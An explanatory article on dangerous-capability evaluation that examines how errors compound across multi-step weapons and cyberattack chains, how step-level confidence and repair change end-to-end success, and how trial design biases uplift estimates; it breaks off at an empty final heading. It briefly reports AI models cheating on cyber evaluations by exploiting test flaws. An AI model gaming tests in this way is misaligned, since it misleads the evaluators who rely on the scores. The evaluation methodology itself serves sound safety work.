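# Error compounding in multi-step weapons protocols and what step-level confidence means for uplift estimates

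## What an uplift estimate measures and why long protocols complicate it

Uplift is the improvement in a user's performance from access to an AI system, compared with a stated baseline such as the internet alone. In AI safety, the word usually concerns misuse. Evaluators estimate how much closer a person would come to producing a chemical or biological weapon, or to breaking into a computer network, with a given model than without it.

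A model's test scores alone do not establish uplift, which also depends on what the user already knows and what else the user could consult. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which non-experts were asked to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools in only one of the four domains.

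AI developers make uplift estimates because their safety policies tie a model's release and safeguards to danger thresholds. Governments also run tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done since 2023, and so do independent researchers. RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran a trial of network attacks commissioned by AISI, and the research group Active Site had novices work in a real biology laboratory.

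### The baseline

A model that recites a textbook adds nothing for a reader who already owns the textbook. Evaluators use a baseline to subtract that kind of help, but they disagree on where to set it. Anthropic measured its Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the April 2025 wording of OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, which refers to the tools of 2021. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group an ordinary search engine. The advantage of a fixed past date is that it captures cumulative gains. If the baseline were updated every year to include the previous year's models, each release might show a negligible gain while the total grew large.

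"Baseline" has a second ambiguity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some researchers use it for the same participants' performance before they had the AI, while others use it for a separate group without AI. People who attempt a task twice improve with practice, so only comparison with a separate, randomly assigned group shows what the AI caused. The paper also criticizes the word "uplift" because it presupposes improvement. AI access can leave performance unchanged or make it worse, so an estimate must allow for a negative result.

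In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate itself rises by a smaller factor. A 4.7-fold rise in odds would take a group from 10 per cent success to about 34 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent.

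A single uplift figure also doesn't apply to every user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their own expertise and physical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and turn the same information into capacity. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, although a modest gain by a state could matter more. The review also advises against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials, because the two measure different things.

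### Why dangerous processes are chains

A chain is a sequence of steps in which each depends on the ones before it. At the coarsest level, weapons production is a chain in which a person must obtain materials, then make the weapon, then deliver it. Gupta and colleagues had experts score each stage of such a chain and then the chain as a whole. Network intrusion is similar, and AISI divides the attack on one of its simulated networks into nine targets. Anthropic studies long tasks rather than single questions because the processes it worries about require knowledge and skill, fail easily and often have many bottlenecks.

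Baking a birthday cake is a simple example of a chain. The baker weighs the ingredients, mixes the batter, bakes it, lets the cake cool and ices it. End-to-end success means completing every step well enough to reach the final goal, in this case a cake that the guests will eat, even if it has blemishes. The step success rate is the probability that the baker gets a step right, given that the earlier steps went right. If a baker ices a sound cake properly 19 times in 20, we can't use that rate to predict how often they would properly ice a collapsed one.

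Now suppose the mixer does not start. This is a visible error, one the baker notices at once, deals with and moves past. Using salt in place of sugar is a silent error. The two look alike, so the baker doesn't notice the mistake until the first bite. Other silent errors are never discovered. For example, the baker uses the wrong kind of flour, the cake comes out heavy, and the baker blames the oven.

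The salt is also a critical failure, meaning a mistake that by itself guarantees that the whole chain fails. Dropping the finished cake on the floor is a critical error that the baker notices immediately. An oven that runs slightly warm is a silent error, but the cake still turns out fine. When an error is both critical and silent, the baker wastes more work by cooling and icing a cake that nobody can eat.

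Evaluators of dangerous capabilities count critical failures in a similar way. In one of Anthropic's trials, graders checked written laboratory protocols for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would ruin the procedure. Biologists who worked with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, and none produced a complete protocol. AISI's scale also rates a protocol as infeasible if it lacks one essential component. Under pass-or-fail grading, a protocol with one such mistake scores the same as a protocol with ten, even though the difference is large for a user who can get a draft corrected.

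### Confidence in a single step

Step-level confidence is an estimate of how likely each step is to be right. A model may state it as a percentage, or software may derive it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or from the agreement among several answers to the same question. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) gives a version for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. This version is the probability, estimated before the agent takes a proposed action, that the action will advance the task.

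*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined in long tasks because they allow many valid routes, so confidence should track the eventual success of the whole task. This argument is strong for an agent that explores freely but weaker for a written procedure with a fixed order, where an expert can usually tell whether a given instruction would work.

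A confidence flag marks a step when the model's confidence in it falls below a chosen level. Whether flags fall on the steps that are wrong depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right steps from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Calibration, by contrast, is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A calibrated model is right on nine in ten of the steps it rates at 90 per cent.

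A model can have either property without the other. Suppose two models each write the same four-step recipe with a mistake in step 3, and the same pattern of ratings recurs over many recipes.

| Step | Outcome | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 99% | 75% |
| 2 | right | 97% | 75% |
| 3 | wrong | 90% | 75% |
| 4 | right | 98% | 75% |

Model A is badly calibrated. Its average confidence is 96 per cent although only three steps in four are right, and the steps it rates at 90 per cent are always wrong. But it always gives the wrong step its lowest rating, so flagging everything below 95 per cent would catch that step and no other. Model B is perfectly calibrated, since three quarters of the steps it rates at 75 per cent are right, but its ratings are useless for finding the mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues,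 2026) makes the general point that a constant score equal to the overall success rate is always calibrated but uninformative.

The example also shows that a badly chosen flag level can mislead. If the level were 80 per cent, model A would flag no steps, and a user might think the recipe was sound. A user who started with the lowest-ranked step would find the mistake at the first check.

Real models show this kind of overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through long tasks averaged 77 per cent confidence in eventual success, but only 31 per cent of the tasks succeeded. Confidence at that stage was also a poor predictor of which tasks would fail. A gap that size would be tolerable if confidence had reliably ranked the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

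### The argument from cheap checks

Evaluators often read a low rate of end-to-end success as a sign that a model adds little danger. The case against that reading has three steps:

1. Errors multiply along a chain, so unaided end-to-end success is low. Twenty steps with a step success rate of 95 per cent each give about 36 per cent overall.
2. Confidence flags show the user where to check, so a few checks recover much of the loss.
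3. An estimate of uplift built on unaided end-to-end success may then be too low.

"Unaided" here means that nobody checks or corrects the model's steps. Each of these claims can fail, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

Low end-to-end success is well documented. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the RAND trial, in which nearly all of the 157 participants failed the harder attack chains with or without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's laboratory trial, in which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core workflow, although the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Multiplying step success rates is an uncertain explanation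 of such figures because it assumes that nobody repairs a mistake later in the chain. As Lin and colleagues note, agents that retry a failed action or change their plan break that assumption. Some laboratory failures also come from a lack of hands-on practice, which checking written instructions cannot fix.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about flags, which in turn depends on how many steps a user can verify or take to an expert. Suppose a 20-step chain contains one silent error and the user can check two steps. Two random checks find the error one time in ten. If the wrong step has the lowest confidence, the first check finds it. If the model is equally confident in its right and wrong steps, checking the flagged steps works no better than checking at random, and if it is more confident in the wrong ones, the flags direct checks away from the error. Even after finding the error,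 the user still needs a correction that works.

Findings conflict on whether models assign lower confidence to their wrong steps. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) covers dialogue and reasoning with tools, and finds that scoring each step generally improves error detection. Lin and colleagues tested four models and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step's position in the run. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, on average, as they worked through software tasks. The last two results concern forecasts of final success, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model can identify a wrong step.

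Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic complained that it stated speculative predictions with the same confidence as established protocol steps, a pattern that would make confidence flags worthless. Anthropic reported a related problem with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while users who did not know how carried the errors forward. A good flag would most help someone who cannot tell where to challenge the model. But that person is also the least able to check the flagged step alone, so the flag's value may depend on access to an expert.

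Even if flags work, a particular estimate may not be too low. Participants in a trial can look things up and try again, and the result already includes whatever checking they did. Any shortfall comes from checks that a real user would make but participants did not, so it is a more serious worry for tests of a model working alone. The baseline can also change, because a person with only the internet may be able to consult an expert. If checks help both groups about equally, uplift hardly changes. The evidence is thinnest for this last claim. The trials by Aguirre and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not, so neither isolates the effect of flags. Isolating it would require comparing people with the same model and the same checking budget, only some of whom see the confidence attached to each step.

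## Dividing a long protocol into steps that can be scored

A step success rate depends on how the evaluator defines a step. Before anyone attempts the protocol, the evaluator must decide where each step ends, whether to score it pass/fail or allow partial credit, which mistakes count as critical failures, and whether a participant who fails one step may start the next. Two evaluators who make different choices can report very different success rates for the same work.

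### Where a step ends

A good place to end a step is where someone can observe whether it worked. A baker who tastes the batter can score the mixing before the cake goes into the oven. If nobody tastes it, batter made with salt instead of sugar passes, and the failure is wrongly recorded under baking or icing.

The size of each step also matters. If baking the whole cake counts as one step, graders can't tell from a bad cake what went wrong. Counting every spoonful of flour as a step makes graders spend their time scoring things nobody gets wrong, and it raises the average step success rate towards 100 per cent even though the baker is no better.

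For the same reason, the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) lists 32 steps for one range, The Last Ones, and 7 for another, Cooling Tower. The shorter range is harder, since in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* the same version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If all the steps within a range were equally hard, those results would imply step success rates of about 98 per cent for The Last Ones and 84 per cent for Cooling Tower. Some of that difference may come from how finely the designers divided each range, so an evaluator can't apply a step success rate from one chain to another.

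### Ten novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers randomly split ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory into two groups of five. One group had only the internet, and the other also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model.

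Participants had to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and then produce a protein, which is a routine and harmless task. It took three days, and each day's work depended on the day before. Overnight growth was the main sign of whether a day's work had succeeded. Participants who failed could try a second time, and the laboratory tested the finished samples for the protein.

| Measure | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
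|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Passed all three days, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The internet group's end-to-end success rate is 20, 60 or 40 per cent, depending on which of the last three rows the evaluator reports. The AI group's rate is 40 percentage points higher on the first attempt and 20 points higher on the other two measures. None of these differences is strong evidence of uplift, and the researchers say the study was too small for statistical significance. Four of the ten participants finished on the first attempt. If the AI had made no difference, a random split of the ten would still have put at least three of those four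 in the AI group about 26 per cent of the time.

The last row also shows that the daily scores can count a failure as a success. Over both attempts, seven people reached day 3 and all seven passed it, but the laboratory found no protein in two of their samples. Bacteria can grow well overnight without making the protein, so a sample can pass a growth test and still be useless for the final goal.

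Day 2 has a different weakness. It combined four operations into a single pass-or-fail score. Five of the nine people who attempted it the first time failed, and the score doesn't show whether they all failed at the same operation.

### Expert help and second attempts

Participants who said they were stuck could get help from an expert, who might, for example, help them write another prompt without giving away the next step. The expert also gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This help was meant to get everyone through as much of the protocol as possible, which is sensible in a pilot, but it means the pass rates partly reflect the expert's help.

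Suppose ten people attempt a step. Four pass alone, three pass after an expert's hint, and three fail. The success rate with an expert on call is 70 per cent. The unaided rate is somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent, because some of the three who took a hint might have solved the problem alone. An evaluator can report that range only by recording who had help. The results table from Los Alamos lists passes and failures but does not mark which of them followed an expert's advice.

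Help can also shrink the gap between groups if people without AI get stuck more often and so receive more of the expert's time. Romero-Severson and colleagues found their task too easy to separate the groups well, since most of the internet group eventually finished. They caution against taking this at face value because they had helped people who were stuck.

Help on request is also limited, because participants ask only about errors they notice. An unnoticed error can still make the chain fail at the final test, even with an expert on call.

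Second attempts should be scored separately from first attempts, because pooling the two would give a step success rate that describes neither. Six people at Los Alamos made a second attempt, and three of them got through all three days. They had practice, an expert's guidance and knowledge of where they had failed, and two of them restarted at day 2 without repeating day 1. Their results are useful for estimating what a persistent user with some expert contact could do.

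### Why later steps look easier than they are

Everyone at Los Alamos who attempted day 3 passed it. The day may have been easy, but on the first attempt only four of the ten got that far, all of whom had already passed two days of laboratory work, and nobody knows how the other six would have done.

The people who reach a late step are not typical of those who started, which is a form of selection bias. Suppose 2,000 participants attempt a chain of three equally hard steps, and anyone who fails a step drops out. Half are careful and pass each step 90 per cent of the time, while the careless half pass each step 50 per cent of the time.

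| Step | Attempts | Passes | Observed pass rate | Pass rate if all 2,000 attempted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,060 | 76% | 70% |
| 3 | 1,060 | 854 | 81% | 70% |

The steps seem to get easier only because the mix of participants has changed. By step 3, careful people make up more than three quarters of those still in the chain.

The same effect can make a helpful model look harmful. Suppose a second group of 2,000 people has an AI model that gets everyone through step 1 but doesn't help after that. The careless people who would otherwise have dropped out now reach step 2 with everyone else, and 70 per cent of the group pass it. In the group without AI, 76 per cent of those who reach step 2 pass. Someone comparing the groups at step 2 alone would conclude that AI had made people worse, although 53 per cent of the AI group finish the whole chain,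 compared with 43 per cent of the group without AI.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but not after people drop out. The safe way to compare them at a late step is by the share of each group's original members who got past it. For the Los Alamos groups, those shares were one in five and three in five after day 2.

### Letting everyone attempt every segment

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a protocol into segments that a participant can attempt even after failing the one before. This isolates the point of failure and ensures that every participant attempts every part. They also recommend a task so hard that few or no people without AI can complete it, because a task that most of them can complete leaves no room to measure uplift. On a task that hard, an unsegmented study would collect almost no data on the later steps.

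The evaluator gives every participant a sound starting sample for each segment. This fits the definition of a step success rate, which assumes that the earlier steps went right. Even participants whose own earlier work succeeded should receive the sample. If only those who failed receive one, it alerts them to an error they might not have noticed. The evaluator should also keep and test what each participant produced.

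Starting each segment with a fresh sample removes any damage a participant would have carried forward, such as a weak culture that survives one day and fails the next. Multiplying the segment pass rates can also give the wrong completion rate. In the example of 2,000 people, every segment would show a pass rate of 70 per cent, which gives 34 per cent when multiplied across three segments. The true completion rate is 43 per cent, because the same careful people tend to pass every step. If resources allow, a study should therefore have some participants attempt the segments and others run the whole chain without a reset.

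### Steps reached and runs completed

AI models are cheaper to test than people, so AISI can run the same model through a range ten times and report both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the range The Last Ones and finished 3 of its 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps, and no model before Mythos Preview had finished the range.

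Both figures are needed because counting only complete runs would have given Opus 4.6 the same zero as a model that failed at the first step, and the average doesn't show whether a model ever finishes. The average also combines complete and incomplete runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps.

Dividing 22 by 32 gives 69 per cent, which understates the step success rate because it counts steps the model never reached as failures. If the model had a 69 per cent chance of completing each step, about 6 runs in a million would finish all 32.

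Results for The Last Ones have changed quickly. A later checkpoint (a newer saved state) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, reached step 17 on average and finished 1 run in 10. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best completion rates were 6 and 7 in 10.

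A step count shows where a model stopped but not why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model could stall because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for uplift, since a human partner might supply one missing skill far more easily than take over the planning. For example, the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had stalled in a part of the range that didn't involve them and so had barely been tested on them.

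The number of steps a model completes also depends on how long it is allowed to work. AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. A grader who checks only the result will also credit a model with a skill it never used if the model reached that result by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

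Step counting is harder still on the newest range, a better defended network described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its designers planted no route for an attacker to find, so there is no fixed list of steps to count. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. All-or-nothing scores don't show whether the older model nearly succeeded or got nowhere. One remedy is to score what a model has achieved by a given point, whatever route it took.

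A setup error also started the Astra models further inside the network than the researchers had intended, so the models skipped part of the chain. Their results are sound evidence only about the part they attempted. Evaluators should therefore record where every attempt began.

### Partial credit and critical failures

Written protocols raise a different difficulty, because a grader can give partial credit. Anthropic scores models on two long virology tasks using a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and treats an overall score above 0.80 as notable. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other, where its predecessor Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.82.

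The newer model, Mythos 5, scored slightly lower and dropped below the line. Anthropic did not regard this as a real loss of ability, because Mythos 5 often left out small sub-steps that earn points on the rubric and typically gave shorter answers than Opus 4.7. That seems right about what the model knows, but the omissions could still matter to a user. An expert fills in an obvious sub-step without thinking, while a novice may not know that it exists. More detail doesn't always help novices, though. Some at Los Alamos complained that o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed the work down. A grader can check whether the model knows a missing sub-step by asking about it, and if it answers correctly, the omission was a matter of style.

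A more serious flaw of averaging is that good work in one place can hide a fatal mistake in another. On a rubric with 20 equal points, a protocol that misses only one point scores 0.95, even if that point is critical and the protocol doesn't work. It would rank above a working protocol that scores 0.75 because it leaves out five helpful explanations.

Strict grading, in which an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, can give a much lower score than partial credit for the same work. According to a reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5, the model met 92 per cent of the individual criteria in legal work but met all of them on only 17 per cent of tasks. Whether 17 per cent is too harsh depends on how many of the missed criteria would have ruined the work. An evaluator can find out by recording critical failures separately from the partial score. Anthropic did this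 for Mythos Preview, and *Section 2*, an online digest of the results, lists average rubric scores beside counts of critical failures.

Whether a mistake is critical depends on the goal and the rules about retries. Uneven icing that would lose a baking competition wouldn't matter at a child's party. Failing day 2 at Los Alamos ended that attempt, but the participant could make a second one. Evaluators should fix the goal, the retry rules and the list of critical failures before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a mistake minor because the person who made it did well elsewhere.

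### What to record at each step

Romero-Severson and colleagues advise recording whether the participant completed each segment and the number and type of mistakes made in it, and they prefer measurements to an observer's impression. The number of attempts and the time taken are also worth recording, as in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which reports signs that novices with AI needed fewer attempts.

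Most score sheets don't record whether or when anyone noticed an error. In early trials at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. That mistake wasted time and caused confusion, but the user could see immediately that something was wrong. The two samples that contained no protein passed every daily check, and the problem was discovered only at the final test. A plain list of errors would give both kinds equal weight.

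The evaluator should log when an error occurs separately from when it is discovered, because the participant may have wasted the work done in between. It is also worth asking for the participant's or the model's confidence before anyone reveals the result, because afterwards it is too late to learn whether their confidence was low in the step that failed.

| Record | Detail to note |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The participant's own earlier work, or a sound sample from the evaluator |
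| Result | Pass or fail on a test chosen in advance, with any partial score kept separate |
| Critical failure | Whether the mistake alone would ruin the chain |
| Effort | Number of attempts, time taken and, for a model, tokens used |
| Help | Who gave it, what it was and how the step stood beforehand |
| Route | Whether the participant did the intended work or exploited a flaw in the test |
| Confidence | How sure the participant or model was before learning the result |
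| Error noticed | Who noticed it, if anyone, and when: at once, at a later step or at the final test |

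## Calculating how step errors combine

An evaluator calculates the chance of completing a chain of steps by multiplying the steps' success rates. Suppose a baker weighs the ingredients correctly 95 per cent of the time and, when the weighing is right, mixes the batter correctly 95 per cent of the time. Both steps go right in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of attempts. Twenty such steps all go right in 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of attempts. Under this product rule, if each of n steps has the same success rate p, the end-to-end success rate is pⁿ.

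The rule also gives the number of steps, n, that someone can complete with a chosen chance of success, s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that single-step tests can hide progress on long tasks.

| Step success rate | Success over 20 steps | Longest chain with at least a 50% chance | Longest chain with at least an 80% chance |
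|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

Raising per-step reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, cuts the error rate to a tenth, so a chain can be about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success.

This sensitivity makes the result unreliable when the step success rate comes from a small sample. If an evaluator sees 95 successes in 100 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 88.7 to 98.4 per cent. Over 20 steps, those rates give end-to-end success rates of 9 and 72 per cent. An evaluator who multiplies should therefore apply the calculation to the whole interval.

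Risk analysts already use the product rule. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of network attacks in which an attack succeeds only if every step does. They generally included only steps whose failure would ruin the whole attack. They call this a first-order approximation because it ignores partial success and optional steps that improve an attacker's chances. They also simplified by asking experts for a single success rate for every use of a tactic within an attack, although an attacker who has done something once may find it easier the second time.

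Multiplying the step success rates gives the exact chance of completing the protocol if each rate applies to people who reach that step having done every earlier step correctly. The calculation goes wrong when the evaluator uses other rates, such as an average over different kinds of steps or people, or when the protocol can still succeed after a mistake.

### Twenty unequal steps

Suppose a chain has 20 abstract steps, of which 15 are easy and succeed 99 per cent of the time each, and five are hard and succeed 70 per cent of the time each. All 15 easy steps succeed 86 per cent of the time, and all five hard steps succeed 16.8 per cent of the time. The success rate for the whole chain is 0.99¹⁵ × 0.70⁵, or 14.5 per cent.

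The average step success rate is 91.75 per cent. An evaluator who had only that average would calculate 0.9175²⁰, or 17.9 per cent, which is too high. Using the average overstates the chain's success rate whenever the steps differ, because for a given average the product is largest when all the steps are equal. The error is modest here but can be much larger. A chain with 19 perfect steps and one impossible step never succeeds, but its average is 95 per cent, which would give an estimate of 36 per cent.

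The hard steps cause nearly all of the loss. Making all 15 easy steps perfect would raise end-to-end success only from 14.5 to 16.8 per cent, while bringing each of the five hard steps up to 99 per cent would raise it to 82 per cent. It therefore matters whether a user can tell which steps are hard.

### Differences between users

Variation between people has the opposite effect. Suppose half of the users get each step right 99 per cent of the time and the other half 91 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, the better half finish 82 per cent of the time and the weaker half 15 per cent, so average success is 48 per cent. Using the average step rate of 95 per cent for everyone would give 36 per cent.

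The selection effect from the three-step example also applies here. Among those who reach step 20 without a mistake, the pass rate is 97.7 per cent, not 95, so multiplying the pass rates from a segmented trial would give 36 per cent instead of 48.

Neither figure describes any individual user. If the concern is a careful, practised person, the relevant figure is 82 per cent. An evaluator with enough data should therefore calculate end-to-end success for each kind of user before averaging.

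### Repairing errors

So far, any mistake has ended the chain. But a baker who notices salt in the batter can throw it out and start the batter again. Let d be the share of errors that somebody notices in time, and r the share of those that the person then repairs. A step can end well in two ways. Either it goes right at once, with probability p, or it goes wrong, somebody notices and the repair works, with probability (1 − p) × d × r. The step success rate after repair is therefore

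p + (1 − p)dr.

If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, catching and repairing half of the errors raises that chance to 97.5 per cent. Over 20 steps, the chance that the whole protocol succeeds rises from 36 to 60 per cent.

| Share of errors noticed and repaired (d × r) | 20 steps at 95% | Mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 14.5% |
| One quarter | 47% | 25% |
| One half | 60% | 41% |
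| Three quarters | 78% | 65% |

Because d and r multiply, a low value of either limits the result. Someone who notices half of the errors and repairs half of those fixes only a quarter of all the errors.

A single value of d can also mislead. Suppose users of the mixed chain notice and repair every error on the easy steps but notice none on the hard steps. Success rises only to 16.8 per cent, so an evaluator needs to know which errors people notice as well as how many.

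The same arithmetic applies to harmless mistakes. If half of all errors are not critical and cause no further problems, the chance of success again rises from 36 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the rates at which each step is done flawlessly gives the chance that the whole chain is flawless, which may be much lower than the chance that it works.

The formula leaves out the resources needed for repair. It also holds only if the repair introduces no new error and the original error is found early enough to fix.

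### Repeating the chain

A user who fails can also start again. The mixed chain fails 85.5 per cent of the time, so five independent runs all fail with probability 0.855⁵, or 46 per cent, and the chance of at least one success is 54 per cent. This takes up to five times as much time and material as a single run, and reaching a 90 per cent chance would take 15 runs.

Those figures are useful only to someone who can tell which run worked. If failed and successful runs give products that look the same and the user has no test, picking one of the five at random gives a 14.5 per cent chance of getting a working one, the same as a single run.

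The runs must also be independent, and often they aren't, since a person who has misunderstood an instruction is likely to misunderstand it again. In the group of better and weaker users above, 48 per cent succeed in one run. If their runs were independent, 96 per cent would succeed at least once in five runs, but only 78 per cent do, because the weaker half accounts for most of the failures.

AI systems also tend to get the same result when they repeat a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at 228 software tasks. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, they found that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent predicted if runs were independent. An evaluator who uses a single-run success rate to calculate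 the chance of success over several attempts, treating them as independent, will therefore tend to overstate how much repeated attempts help.

Repeating a failed step takes much less work than repeating the whole chain, but only if the user sees the failure at once. Suppose the user of the mixed chain can do this and can retry each failed step once. A hard step then succeeds 91 per cent of the time, and the whole chain 62 per cent. This is a higher chance of success than five full runs give, and it takes fewer than 22 step attempts on average instead of up to 100.

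A second route to the same result works like a second attempt if the attacker can try both. Murray and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which the attacker must commit to a single method. If two independent methods each work 70 per cent of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 91 per cent chance of success, compared with 70 per cent for one who must choose. An evaluator who models the chain as a single fixed route will underestimate the chance of end-to-end success when the attacker can try alternatives.

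### Errors that lead to more errors

The horizon formula assumes that the step success rate stays the same throughout the chain. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so simple that neither poor planning nor missing knowledge could explain a failure. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

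Almost all of the models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99 per cent per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50 per cent for 68 turns. The models also got worse at single updates as the task went on, even though the researchers scored each update regardless of whether the previous total was right.

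Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because the models were reacting to mistakes in it. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, though the drop almost disappeared in very large models. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning.

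Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were largely unaffected. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers suggest that training which rewards a correct result may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that these models' input doesn't include their earlier reasoning, so they start each turn fresh. Telling a model to check its previous answers did not reliably solve the problem.

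Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80 per cent accuracy, which by the product rule implies about one error in 10,000 additions. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. These models date from 2025 and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues note that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world. They also reviewed records of failed runs on three more realistic tests for AI agents and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they caution that whether a step in such a run was correct is often a matter of opinion.

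Self-conditioning has little effect on the product rule, which already counts a chain as failed at its first error. It matters more when a chain can survive a mistake. If a model's error stays in its record after someone has repaired the damage, the model may do worse on later steps, and the repair formula will overestimate the chance of success. Self-conditioning can also distort the measured step success rate. A rate averaged over whole runs includes the steps after the first error, and if the model does worse on those, the average is too low to use in the product rule.

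*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that an error can persist once it is in a model's past output. A small model, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, processed a ledger one record at a time and numbered each record. Without intervention, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's past output by ten, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When software supplied the true count before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps.

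In that experiment, the same model never repaired the error unaided and always repaired it with outside help. The step success rate also fell when irrelevant text was inserted before each record, with numbering errors in all 20 runs. A rate measured under tidy conditions may not hold in a long, cluttered session, so an evaluator should measure it at several points in a chain of realistic length.

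### The half-life of an AI agent

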